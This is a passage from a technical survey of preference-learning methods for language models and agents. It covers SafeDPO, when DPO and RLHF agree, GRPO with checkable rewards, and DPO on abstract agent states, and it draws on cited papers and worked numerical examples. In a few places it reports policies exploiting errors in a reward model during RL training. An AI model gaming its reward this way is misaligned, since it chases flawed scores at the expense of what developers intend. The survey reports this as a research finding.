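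*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and requires every response to have a cost of zero or less. The best policy then gives unsafe responses zero probability and reweights the safe ones by reward as usual. To approximate this policy, the method edits the helpfulness pairs. It keeps a pair unchanged if the preferred response is safe, swaps the two responses if only the rejected one is safe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. It then runs standard DPO on the edited pairs, with an optional margin that pushes harder towards the safe response when only one of the two is safe. The method needs no cost model, second stage or λ, but it ignores degrees of harm. On their conference poster, Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% safe responses, "at the cost of conservativeness".

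Even this method guarantees safety only at an exact optimum. No language model can reach that optimum, because a model's output layer gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero. Training may also not make harmful responses any less likely if they are unlike those in the data.

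## Choosing between DPO and reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF and the DPO methods that replace it optimise the same constrained objective in different ways, and developers face a similar choice when there is no cost limit. DPO and RLHF share a best policy in theory, but they often produce different policies in practice because reward models and policies have limited capacity, labels are scarce, and only reinforcement learning routinely trains on responses generated during training.

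### When both methods give the same policy

Let R be the set of reward functions that a reward model can learn. Each reward function r in R has a best policy π_r under the KL-penalised objective, and together these policies form a class, Π_R. For any pair, β times the margin of π_r equals the difference between the two rewards, so

Bradley-Terry loss of r = DPO loss of π_r

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use this identity to prove that the methods agree when rewards and policies are unrestricted. The same argument works when rewards are restricted to R and policies to Π_R. If r̂ has the lowest Bradley-Terry loss in R, then π_r̂ has the lowest DPO loss in Π_R. Given r̂, the second stage of RLHF also produces π_r̂. This result doesn't depend on the sign of the reference policy's log-probability gap, on which Yang and colleagues base their conditional equivalence.

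Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, use an equivalence of this kind to analyse the primal-dual algorithm PD-DPO. They restrict rewards to between −R_max and R_max, and DPO to policies whose implicit rewards fit in that range. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, no margin can exceed 20, so even a pair with a single label has a finite best margin. They add that researchers typically use such bounds for analysis without enforcing them in training.

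The result requires that the policy class is exactly the one the reward class implies and that the reinforcement learning stage can reach π_r̂. In practice neither condition is guaranteed, because the reward model and the policy are separate networks with different output layers.

### When a constraint separates them

*Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* argues that ordinary limits on training can obscure DPO's link to RLHF. A 2024 workshop abstract with nearly the same wording, *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization*, makes the stronger claim that the link "no longer holds".

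Hu, He and Wipf, who also co-wrote the first paper, had already set out the argument in detail in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They count model size, weight decay, dropout and early stopping as constraints. Training for a single epoch at a fixed learning rate is also a constraint, because the final policy must be reachable in a limited number of updates. They prove that, within a restricted set of policies, the one with the lowest DPO loss can differ from the one that is best for the true reward under the RLHF objective.

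One experiment compared DPO and reinforcement learning on a policy with three possible responses, adding the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. With no penalty, the two methods gave almost identical policies. As the penalty grew, the policies moved considerably further apart.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is a cautious answer with a reward of 0, B is a precise answer with a reward of 1, and C resembles B but contains a serious error and has a reward of −4. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, β is 1, and there are enough labels to determine every preference probability exactly. The trained policy cannot distinguish B from C, so it must give them equal probability.

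Reinforcement learning with the true rewards compares A's reward with the average reward of B and C, which is −1.5, and the best permitted policy gives A a probability of 0.69. DPO uses only how often A wins, which is 27% of comparisons with B and 98% of comparisons with C, an average of 63%. The policy that best fits this average gives A a probability of 0.46. Judges would choose A over C almost every time whether C's reward were −4 or −40, so the labels carry little information about how bad C is.

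Now suppose the reward model, like the policy, must treat B and C identically. The reward difference that best fits the labels is 0.51, and reinforcement learning on that reward also gives A a probability of 0.46. The positive and negative results are therefore compatible, because the methods agree when the same restriction applies to the reward model and the policy but can disagree when it applies only to the policy.

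In practice, DPO often needs a constraint, such as a short training run or a low learning rate, to keep the policy near the reference policy when each pair has only one label. Hu and colleagues conclude that equivalence with RLHF does not by itself explain DPO's success, and that researchers should judge the loss by its own properties under realistic constraints.

To make the point, they derive the same loss without any reward. In terms of the log-probability gaps δ and δ_ref, the DPO loss on a pair is, up to a constant,

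log(e^(−β × δ_ref) + e^(−β × δ))

This expression also results from treating the square roots of the two exponentials as draws from a zero-mean Gaussian with an unknown variance for each pair, then fitting the variance by maximum likelihood. Hu and colleagues, who do not believe that preferences are Gaussian, argue that an implausible derivation can lead to a useful loss, and that a derivation alone is therefore weak evidence in favour of a loss.

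### Whether the reward model or the policy is weaker

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) compares the methods when the reward model, the policy or both cannot represent the right answer. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and scores each final policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty. The table shows these scores for the example, in which the reference policy scores −1.

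| | Reward model separates B and C | Reward model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy separates B and C | RLHF 0.22, DPO 0.22 | RLHF −0.85, DPO 0.22 |
| Policy does not | RLHF −0.73, DPO −0.85 | RLHF −0.85, DPO −0.85 |

Shi and colleagues prove that the first three cells follow a general pattern. DPO and RLHF perform equally well when both the policy and the reward model are adequate. RLHF is at least as good when only the policy is too weak, and DPO is at least as good when only the reward model is too weak. In the last cell, where both are too weak, the methods perform equally well if the two models have matching limits, as they do here. Otherwise, either method can perform better.

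They tested the pattern on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The DPO runs used fresh samples from the policy. RLHF did better than DPO when only the policy was weakened, but worse when only the reward model was weakened or when both were. They attribute the result with both weakened to the reward model being the more limited of the two. Each experiment used three random seeds.

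Judging a finished answer can be much easier than writing one, so a small reward model may do its task well even when a larger policy struggles with its own. InstructGPT combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, but this difference in size alone does not show that the reward model was the bottleneck.

### Why a policy can be harder to fit than a reward

A reward model scores a complete response. A policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists, so the best probability for a token depends on the rewards of everything that might follow. For a token that does not end the response, the value the policy must learn is

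q = β × log E[exp(r/β)]

where the average is over the reference policy's continuations after that token.

Suppose a response has two tokens, and its reward is 1 if the second is "c" and 0 otherwise. The reference policy produces "c" 90% of the time after the first token "a", but only 10% of the time after "b". With β = 1, q is 0.93 for "a" and 0.16 for "b", so the best policy's odds of choosing "a" over "b" are 2.2 times the reference policy's, even though the first token doesn't itself affect the reward. The reward model only needs to learn that "c" as the second token is rewarded, while the policy must also learn how likely the reference policy is to produce "c" after each first token.

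Shi and colleagues compare how much data DPO and a reward model need, using a two-token task in which the first token's reward depends on only k of d features. Given n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of order (k log d)/n. The error of DPO's implicit reward is of order d/n, because including the continuations makes all d features relevant.

This advantage is larger when fewer features matter. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that an effective reward model can rely on 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. If 5% of 4,096 features are relevant, the first error is about 2.4 times smaller than the second, ignoring constant factors.

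The theorem shows that a separate reward model can need less data than DPO, but it does not establish that ordinary reward training achieves this. The faster rate requires an estimator that limits the number of features used, which generally takes too much computation to find exactly at scale. A practical alternative has an error bound of order √((k log d)/n). However, the proof that DPO can do no better than d/n applies only when n is at least about d², and by that point the practical estimator's bound is about 40 times larger than DPO's in this example.

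*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* compares the methods for simple models with linear rewards and log-linear policies. Shi and colleagues summarise its error bounds as being of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/n for DPO, where n is the number of comparisons and d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy parameters. Ignoring constants, RLHF has the smaller error bound until n exceeds d_P²/d_R. This threshold is 1,000 comparisons when each model has 1,000 parameters, and 100,000 when the policy has 10,000 parameters and the reward model has 1,000. These thresholds do not transfer to neural networks, but they suggest that DPO is at a greater disadvantage when the policy is complex and data are limited.

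Experiments on real preference data are consistent with this. Shi and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, once with DPO and once as a reward model that outputs a single number. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on labels for both overall quality and safety.

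Shi and colleagues also cite larger experiments by Razin and colleagues (2026) with Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, in which DPO was worse at learning the reward. One plausible reason is that the implicit reward is a sum over specific tokens, so two answers with the same meaning but different wording can receive quite different scores. A reward model can instead base its score on a summary of the whole answer.

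Poor generalisation matters because the policy will produce responses that are not in the dataset. If the implicit reward is wrong for some kind of response, the policy will produce that kind too often or too rarely, and DPO has no later stage that would reveal the error.

### Preferences that no single score can fit

Neither method can represent circular preferences. If two-thirds of judges prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, the log-odds around the circle add up to 3 log 2, or 2.08, whereas score differences always add up to zero. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates this problem from limited model capacity and defines a measure of the problem that is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. A larger policy reduces errors due to limited capacity but cannot remove those due to circular preferences.

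Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that a more detailed representation can increase total error. A model that cannot distinguish two responses averages over the disagreements about them, but when a more detailed representation separates the responses, those disagreements may appear as circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). In experiments on three real preference datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The paper also extends the theory to DPO.

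The harm probably comes from finite data or imperfect fitting, because a reward model with unlimited data and an unrestricted output layer could ignore the extra detail and do no worse than before. Switching from DPO to RLHF does not help with circular preferences unless the reinforcement learning stage uses something other than a single score fitted to comparisons.

### DPO against PPO in experiments

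Early results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that it matched or beat PPO on the tasks they tried. Shi and colleagues point out that one of those comparisons used a reward model based on GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs. They regard that model as relatively weak, and their theory favours DPO when the reward model is weak.

Comparisons from 2024 were more favourable to reinforcement learning. Ivison and colleagues used the open Tulu 2 models and found that reinforcement learning could beat DPO when the reward model was good. Xu and colleagues (a different group from the inventors of Contrastive PO) tested Llama models on a safety dataset and the APPS programming problems, and found that reinforcement learning was stronger when it had a perfect reward signal. Shi and colleagues cite both results as support for their analysis.

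These results do not isolate the effect of the loss, because PPO also trains on many new responses from the policy, whereas standard DPO uses a fixed dataset. Some of PPO's advantage may therefore come from fresh data, which DPO can also use.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that an objective can perform very differently on fresh samples than on fixed data. SimPO works well on fixed datasets, and it corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning apart from its length normalisation and target margin. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether reinforcement learning on that objective, which rewards varied output, would also work well.

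Researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using an algorithm that needs no critic. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models soon exploited errors in the reward model. At 10⁻⁷ both trained stably, but the 1-billion-parameter model did about as well without the variety term. The 2.8-billion-parameter model exploited the reward even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never beat its starting checkpoint. With a KL penalty instead, it trained stably and improved at 10⁻⁶. These were single runs, so the odd result for the 2.8-billion-parameter model may be partly chance.

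DPO trains on a fixed dataset, which limits the responses that can directly influence training. Reinforcement learning searches for any response with a high score, including those the reward model scores too high, so it depends much more on the reference policy to keep the search close to the kinds of responses the reward model was trained on. The same objective can therefore behave very differently on fixed data and on fresh samples.

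DPO can be unstable too. Çağatan and Akgün also tried to include a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, but could not reproduce the published DPO results with the official code. With the TRL library, DPO failed to beat the fine-tuned starting model and results varied widely between runs. They dropped the dataset from the study.

### Online DPO as a middle course

Online DPO keeps DPO's simple loss but replaces the fixed dataset with pairs of responses that are drawn from the current policy and labelled during training. People can rarely label responses quickly enough, so the labels usually come from a reward model, a judge model or an automatic check.

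The way response pairs are drawn affects how closely online DPO approximates the RLHF objective. Shi and colleagues analyse a scheme called PILAF, which mixes two kinds of pair. Some pairs contain two responses from the current policy. The rest contain one response from a distribution that is closer to the reference policy than the current policy is, and one from a distribution that is further away. With this scheme, the gradient of the online loss closely follows that of the RLHF objective if the implicit rewards are already nearly correct.

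The approximation becomes less accurate as rewards grow, because the logistic function flattens. The bound on its error contains the factor 1/σ′(R_max + d), where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, R_max is the largest reward and d is the largest error in an implicit reward difference. This factor is about 5 when R_max + d is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 10. In the GPT-2 experiments, RLHF's advantage over online DPO likewise grew as the reward scale increased from 0.4 to 4.

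Fresh samples do not compensate for a policy that is too limited. In the three-response example, the policy always produces B and C equally often, so the mix of comparisons never changes and online DPO gives the same result as offline DPO. Shi and colleagues prove that such a gap can remain even with PILAF. They also cite experiments by Swamy and colleagues on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, in which online DPO brought little improvement.

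Online DPO can outperform both standard DPO and RLHF when the policy and the reward model have the same limits, because it fits the comparisons relevant to the policy's current responses. RLHF normally fits its reward model once, on responses from an earlier policy. Developers can narrow that difference by collecting new labels and refitting the reward model during training.

Fresh data helped when Pang and colleagues trained on mathematics in repeated rounds. Chen and colleagues got mixed results from online DPO, which raised one model's score on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered it on Arena-Hard.

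### Checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a final answer with the correct one. In an image-analysis example from *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a response earns a reward of 1 if the region it marks overlaps the correct region by at least 90%.

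Most RLVR systems that Wu and colleagues describe, including DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1, use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and each response's advantage is

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, while a KL penalty discourages moving away from the reference policy. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, the rewards are equal, so the group contributes only the KL penalty.

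Tasks whose outputs a program can check are close to the case in which theory favours reinforcement learning, because the reward does not have to be learned and is exact for whatever the program measures. The reward may still leave out part of the goal, since final-answer checks reward lucky guesses and unit tests can miss a bug.

GRPO also changes the comparison of memory and compute, because it has no critic. Wu and colleagues say that this roughly halves both relative to PPO. The table gives estimated memory for 7-billion-parameter networks, assuming 16 bytes per parameter for a network in training and 2 for a frozen one. The estimates exclude the memory needed to process and generate text.

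| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, critic | reference, reward model | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| GRPO with an automatic check | policy | reference | 126 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference | 126 GB |
| DPO with stored reference log-probabilities | policy | none | 112 GB |

With an automatic check, reinforcement learning needs about as much memory for its networks as DPO does. The larger remaining difference is that reinforcement learning must generate answers during training. If each group has 8 answers of 2,000 tokens, GRPO must generate 16,000 tokens per prompt before it can make an update, producing the tokens within each answer one at a time. DPO can process both stored responses in a pair at once and reuse the same pairs in every trial run.

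### What current pipelines use

Developers who document their training often use both methods in sequence. Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 apply DPO after supervised fine-tuning, then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 also judges its DPO data, including the length filter, partly by the model's performance after reinforcement learning.

Running DPO before GRPO makes sense because GRPO learns only from prompts where some sampled answers succeed and others fail. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of 8 answers contain both a success and a failure. If DPO first raises the success rate to 10%, that share rises to 57%. Starting with DPO also lets developers use preferences about tone, clarity and helpfulness, for which no program can supply a reliable reward.

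Other pipelines use only one of the two methods, or put less weight on DPO. Ling's training used DPO with an NLL term, while DeepSeek-R1 is known mainly for large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The widespread use of DPO before reinforcement learning shows that developers find it worthwhile there, but does not show that it could replace reinforcement learning.

### Conditions that favour each method

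If a program can check the result, reinforcement learning is usually the better choice, provided the policy already succeeds some of the time and the developer can generate many answers. When successes are too rare, DPO or fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions should come first. Online DPO is a reasonable alternative when the developer can generate and check responses in large batches but does not want to maintain a full reinforcement learning system.

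For qualities that only people or judge models can assess, the decision depends on whether a separate reward model would be more accurate than DPO's implicit reward. A developer can test this before starting a reinforcement learning run:

1. Train a policy with DPO and a reward model on the same pairs.
2. Draw several hundred new pairs of responses from the DPO policy and ask people to label them.
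3. Compare how often each reward agrees with the new labels.

Pairs from the original dataset are less useful for this test because the reward has to work on the policy's current outputs. With 500 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the sampling error is about two percentage points, so a lead of one or two points could easily be due to chance. A clear lead for the reward model is a reason to try PPO, GRPO or online DPO, using that model to score outputs. The case for switching is strongest when the policy is small or there are few comparisons.

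If the reward model has no clear advantage, DPO is the better starting point. It requires no generation during training and does not search for responses that a faulty reward model overrates. It suits a developer with a large, varied set of reliable comparisons and a policy whose answers already resemble the preferred ones. If the policy starts producing responses unlike those in the dataset, collecting a new round of labelled pairs from the current policy is a cheaper next step than a full reinforcement learning run.

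## Training policies that see only an abstract state

A policy can treat two situations differently only if its input distinguishes them. In chat training the input is the whole prompt, so this rarely matters. But an agent on a long task may see only a summary of events so far, and a robot may see only a list of nearby objects. DPO can train such policies, but the reduced input limits which preferences they can fit, and the loss is harder to derive for tasks with several steps.

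### What counts as the state

In reinforcement learning, the state is the information on which a policy bases its next action. The single-turn derivation of DPO has one state, the prompt, and one action, the complete response. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same loss token by token. The state is then the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. If V(s) is the future reward to expect from state s under the best policy, after the KL penalty, that policy satisfies

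β × log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the state that follows action a. A token that earns no reward itself but raises the value from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore has an implicit reward of 0.4. Adding up the equation over a whole response cancels every intermediate value, leaving only the total reward and the value of the prompt. The value of the prompt then cancels between the two responses in a pair, as β log Z(x) does in the single-turn derivation.

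An agent alternates between taking actions, such as search queries or commands, and receiving observations from its environment. Its state is usually the full history, meaning the task plus every action and observation so far. This history grows with each step and can exceed the model's context window.

### Merging situations is a constraint

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each situation x to an abstract state φ(x). A policy that sees only φ(x) must give the same answer in every situation that the abstraction merges:

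π(y|x) = π(y|x′) whenever φ(x) = φ(x′)

Training on abstract states is therefore maximum likelihood under this condition. The condition is a hard constraint, but it needs no multiplier or penalty because the policy cannot violate it. The reference policy should receive the same abstract input, because otherwise the log-ratios would not start at zero.

Suppose judges compare responses A and B in two equally common situations, and 90% prefer A in the first and 30% in the second. The table shows the optimum with unlimited labels when A and B are the only possible responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5.

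| | First situation | Second situation | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Best margin of A over B, β = 0.1 | 22.0 | −8.5 | 4.1 |
| Probability of A, β = 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Probability of A, β = 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.0002 | 0.98 |
| Average loss | 0.325 | 0.611 | 0.673 |

The merged policy favours A in the second situation, where 70% of judges prefer B. A low β makes the mistake much worse, because the policy then produces A almost every time. Without merging, the average loss would be 0.468, and a policy that always chose the favoured response would agree with 80% of judges instead of 60%. More labels of the same kind cannot close this gap. The merged policy favours A whenever the first situation accounts for more than a third of the labels.

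Merging situations into one abstract state is harmless if the best policy gives every response the same probability in all of them. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2006 classification of abstractions by what merged situations must share. The strictest kind requires the same rewards and the same chances of moving to each abstract state. A looser kind requires the same value for each action, and the loosest requires only that the policy choose the same action. *Contrastive Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a policy with PPO on learned abstract states, assuming that one action is best throughout each of them. That assumption holds in its test environment, where the policy solved every task.

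### Finding what the abstraction left out

Ordinary training curves do not reveal a harmful merge. In the example, accuracy on held-out pairs would be 60%, which looks like normal disagreement between labellers.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the same problem under the name "hidden context", which covers anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. It proves that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry learning ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the alternatives. This average does not reflect how much each user gains or loses. In the paper's hypothetical example, an assistant advises high school students on university admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students,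 so training makes the assistant mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

The proposed remedy is to estimate a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that a missing variable matters. On a dataset in which some labels recorded helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without information about which labels were which. The same method could show where an abstraction discards too much information.

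Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, look for the missing feature itself. For example, a person tells a robot to throw away a can and demonstrates a path that avoids electronics. A language model given only the instruction would omit a nearby laptop from the abstract state, and the robot would learn the wrong path. Their method searches for pairs of demonstrations that differ despite identical abstract states. It then prompts GPT-4 for an unstated preference that could explain the difference, and asks the person if GPT-4's answer is uncertain. They train the robot by imitation, not DPO, but a developer with preference pairs could similarly look for abstract states with conflicting labels and split those states.

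### Why the partition function returns over several turns

Over several turns, the best policy has a separate partition function Z(s) for every state, and V(s) equals β log Z(s). Two trajectories usually reach different states after their first actions, so their later partition functions do not match. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) works out exactly what remains:

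total reward = β × (sum of log-ratios) + V(s₁) + Σ_t [V(s_{t+1}) − E V(s_{t+1})]

The sum of log-ratios covers only the agent's actions, not the text of the observations. V(s₁), the value of the prompt, cancels as before. The last term measures how much better each new state was than the agent could have expected. If the history and the action fully determine the next observation, as they usually do when a program runs the agent's code, this term is zero and the DPO loss, summed over turns, is exact.

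If observations are random, as with replies from a human user, the loss is biased. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 2 or a state worth 0. Two trajectories with equal implicit rewards but opposite luck differ in true reward by 2, so judges prefer the lucky one 88% of the time. Training would adjust the policy as if the actions had caused that preference. A separate value network can estimate the effect of luck, but adding one reintroduces many of the components of reinforcement learning.

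An abstraction can have a similar effect even in a deterministic environment. If a summary omits whether a door is locked, trying to open the door sometimes works and sometimes fails in what looks to the policy like the same state. The labels then partly reflect a detail the policy cannot see.

### A constraint on visited states and actions

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, avoid separate partition functions by changing the penalty. Their method, DMPO, uses the occupancy measure d(s, a), which describes how often a policy visits state s and takes action a there, with later steps counting for less. The objective penalises the KL divergence between the occupancy measures of the policy and the reference policy, and its formal solution is

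d*(s, a) = d_ref(s, a) × exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z

There is now only one Z for all states and actions. However, each step of a trajectory contributes a copy of β log Z, so the copies cancel only between trajectories of equal length. Shi and colleagues therefore normalise each trajectory's total reward by its length. The resulting loss is DPO with the log-ratio at step t of a T-step trajectory multiplied by

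γᵗ × (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later steps lose importance. With γ = 0.9 and five steps, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16.

The derivation has two weaknesses. First, each state consists of the previous state plus an action and an observation, so a policy cannot always visit states in the proportions the solution requires. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the loss as a good approximation. Second, they calculate a state's occupancy, d, as the probability of a single path, which lets the environment's unknown transition probabilities cancel. That works when the state is the full history, since only one path leads to it. But many histories can lead to the same abstract state, so its occupancy is a sum over paths and the transition probabilities generally do not cancel.

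DMPO was tested on a simulated shopping site (WebShop), text-based science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). Expert trajectories were the preferred examples. The rejected examples were the model's own attempts, many of which contained repeated actions or meaningless words. The table gives rewards averaged over three random seeds.

| Test | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
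|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO usually scored higher than DPO, but by at most 0.025, and DPO did better on familiar ALFWorld tasks. DMPO also has an extra setting to tune, γ. Its clearest advantage was with long rejected trajectories, which quickly reduced DPO's performance on ScienceWorld but had little effect on DMPO's.

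### Learning to predict the next state

Dual preference optimisation (D²PO), from Wang, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner*, trains a model that plans household tasks from images. It adds two DPO losses, one for choosing an action and one for predicting its result:

loss = L_action + λ × L_state

In the second loss, the model receives the current state and an action. The preferred response describes the result of that action, such as "the plate is on the table, and the agent is holding the cup", and the rejected response describes what a different action would have led to.

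The pairs come from a tree search in a simulator. At each step the model proposes several actions, and the search scores each one using GPT-4o's rating and whether the action is possible. When a branch reaches the goal, its actions become preferred responses and the alternatives at each step become rejected ones. The researchers used about 4,500 examples for fine-tuning and 15,000 for preference training, with λ = 1. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

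| Model | Scenes | Fine-tuning | DPO on actions | D²PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | familiar | 44.6 | 53.9 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | new | 50.8 | 57.6 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | familiar | 41.4 | 49.5 | 54.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | new | 48.1 | 58.8 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | familiar | 43.0 | 46.1 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | new | 50.3 | 52.3 | 57.6 |

Adding state prediction to DPO improved results by 3 to 5 percentage points in all six comparisons. With 549 tasks in familiar scenes and 646 in new ones, a single gain of that size could be partly chance, but the consistency makes a real benefit likely. The predicted descriptions are a kind of abstract state, but the policy still chooses actions from the full history of images and actions, not from the descriptions.

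### Preferences over subgoals

*Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) shortens the sequence of decisions instead of abstracting the state. In its method, DIPPER, a higher-level policy gives a robot a new subgoal every K steps, and a lower-level policy is trained with reinforcement learning to reach it. With K = 10, a 100-step task needs only ten higher-level decisions.

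In ordinary hierarchical reinforcement learning, the reward for a subgoal keeps changing as the lower level improves. DIPPER instead trains the higher level with DPO on pairs of subgoal sequences. It automatically labels as preferred the sequence that brought the robot within range of the final goal more often. These labels stay fixed, but they reflect the lower level's skill when the data were collected.

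The higher level might also set subgoals that the lower level cannot reach. Singh and colleagues therefore start from a constraint that the lower level must do as well on each subgoal as the best possible lower level would. They turn this constraint into a penalty with a fixed weight λ, which gives each subgoal g the implicit reward

β × log π(g|s) + λ × (lower level's shortfall on g)

Robotics has no suitable pretrained model to serve as the reference policy, so the method uses a uniform one, and the formula has no reference term. If the preferred sequence contains subgoals with a large shortfall, the loss is already low and training does less to make those subgoals more probable. With λ = 1, a total shortfall of 1 reduces the weight of an otherwise undecided pair from 0.5β to 0.27β.

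The shortfall measures how much the lower level still has to learn, not whether a subgoal can be reached. Even the best lower level would earn almost no reward for an unreachable subgoal, so the shortfall for that subgoal is close to zero. The loss also has no term for luck, although the same subgoal can lead to different states.

In simulations with five random seeds, DIPPER improved on earlier methods by up to 40% in three robotic manipulation tasks, where every method received one human demonstration. Three of the earlier methods beat DIPPER on the easier maze task. Removing the shortfall term or the hierarchy made DIPPER's results worse.

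### Searching for compact agent states

Chittepu and colleagues keep the policy fixed and learn the abstraction. A short Python program updates the agent's state after each step from the previous state, the latest action and the new observation:

s_t = φ(s_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1})

The search looks for a program that gives the agent a high success rate with few input tokens. It accepts only programs that keep at least 90% of the success rate the same agent achieves with its full history. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, proposes changes to existing programs and tries up to three times to repair a new program that fails this condition. Luna is also the agent. The method doesn't use preference pairs or DPO.

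The table shows results on held-out tasks for six of the ten task families.

| Task family | Success, full history | Success, abstract state | Input tokens, full history | Input tokens, abstract state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 1.00 | 0.96 | 281 | 82 |
| Heat and place | 0.74 | 0.85 | 555 | 172 |
| Two objects | 0.90 | 0.86 | 430 | 402 |
| Classification | 0.50 | 0.44 | 395 | 169 |
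| Genetics | 0.67 | 0.83 | 401 | 247 |
| Forces | 0.42 | 0.75 | 394 | 412 |

Over three runs of all ten families, success was 1.7 percentage points higher with abstract states than with full histories (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 5.3). Some individual results varied widely between runs, such as the full-history agent's score on the forces tasks, which ranged from 0.42 to 0.92.

The search tests its condition on only 6 to 32 training tasks per family, so the condition may not hold on other tasks. On the held-out classification tasks, success fell from 8 of 16 to 7 of 16, slightly more than the permitted 10%.

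For the pick-and-place tasks, the learned program records the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target's location, what the agent is holding and the current phase of the task. A developer can read the program to see what it discards. In the two-object and forces tasks, the search found programs that record little more than a list of recent events, which is why they saved few or no tokens.

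*CoMem* (2026) sets a stricter goal. It uses GRPO to train a memory model whose summaries lead the agent to act as it would with the full history. Chittepu and colleagues prove that, for the same tolerance, requiring similar behaviour in this way never allows a more compact state than limiting only the loss of success.

### DPO on compressed histories

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to DPO on abstract states. Its agents summarise their history when it exceeds 4,096 tokens. They then often repeat an earlier action and get exactly the same observation, which the researchers call a loop. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and 57.3% with summaries.

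Lost information explains part of the increase in repeated actions. When the researchers deleted the record of the latest action from 300 compressed histories, the agent repeated that action 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. But in a quarter of runs with summaries, the agent repeated an action that its input still recorded verbatim. Preference training can address this second problem.

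In each training pair, the rejected response is a looping action, and the preferred response is the first different, non-looping action later in the same run. Training used 8,000 such pairs and ordinary DPO at β = 0.05.

| Qwen3-8B on CodeGym | Tasks with loops | Success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Summaries, before DPO | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Summaries, after DPO | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

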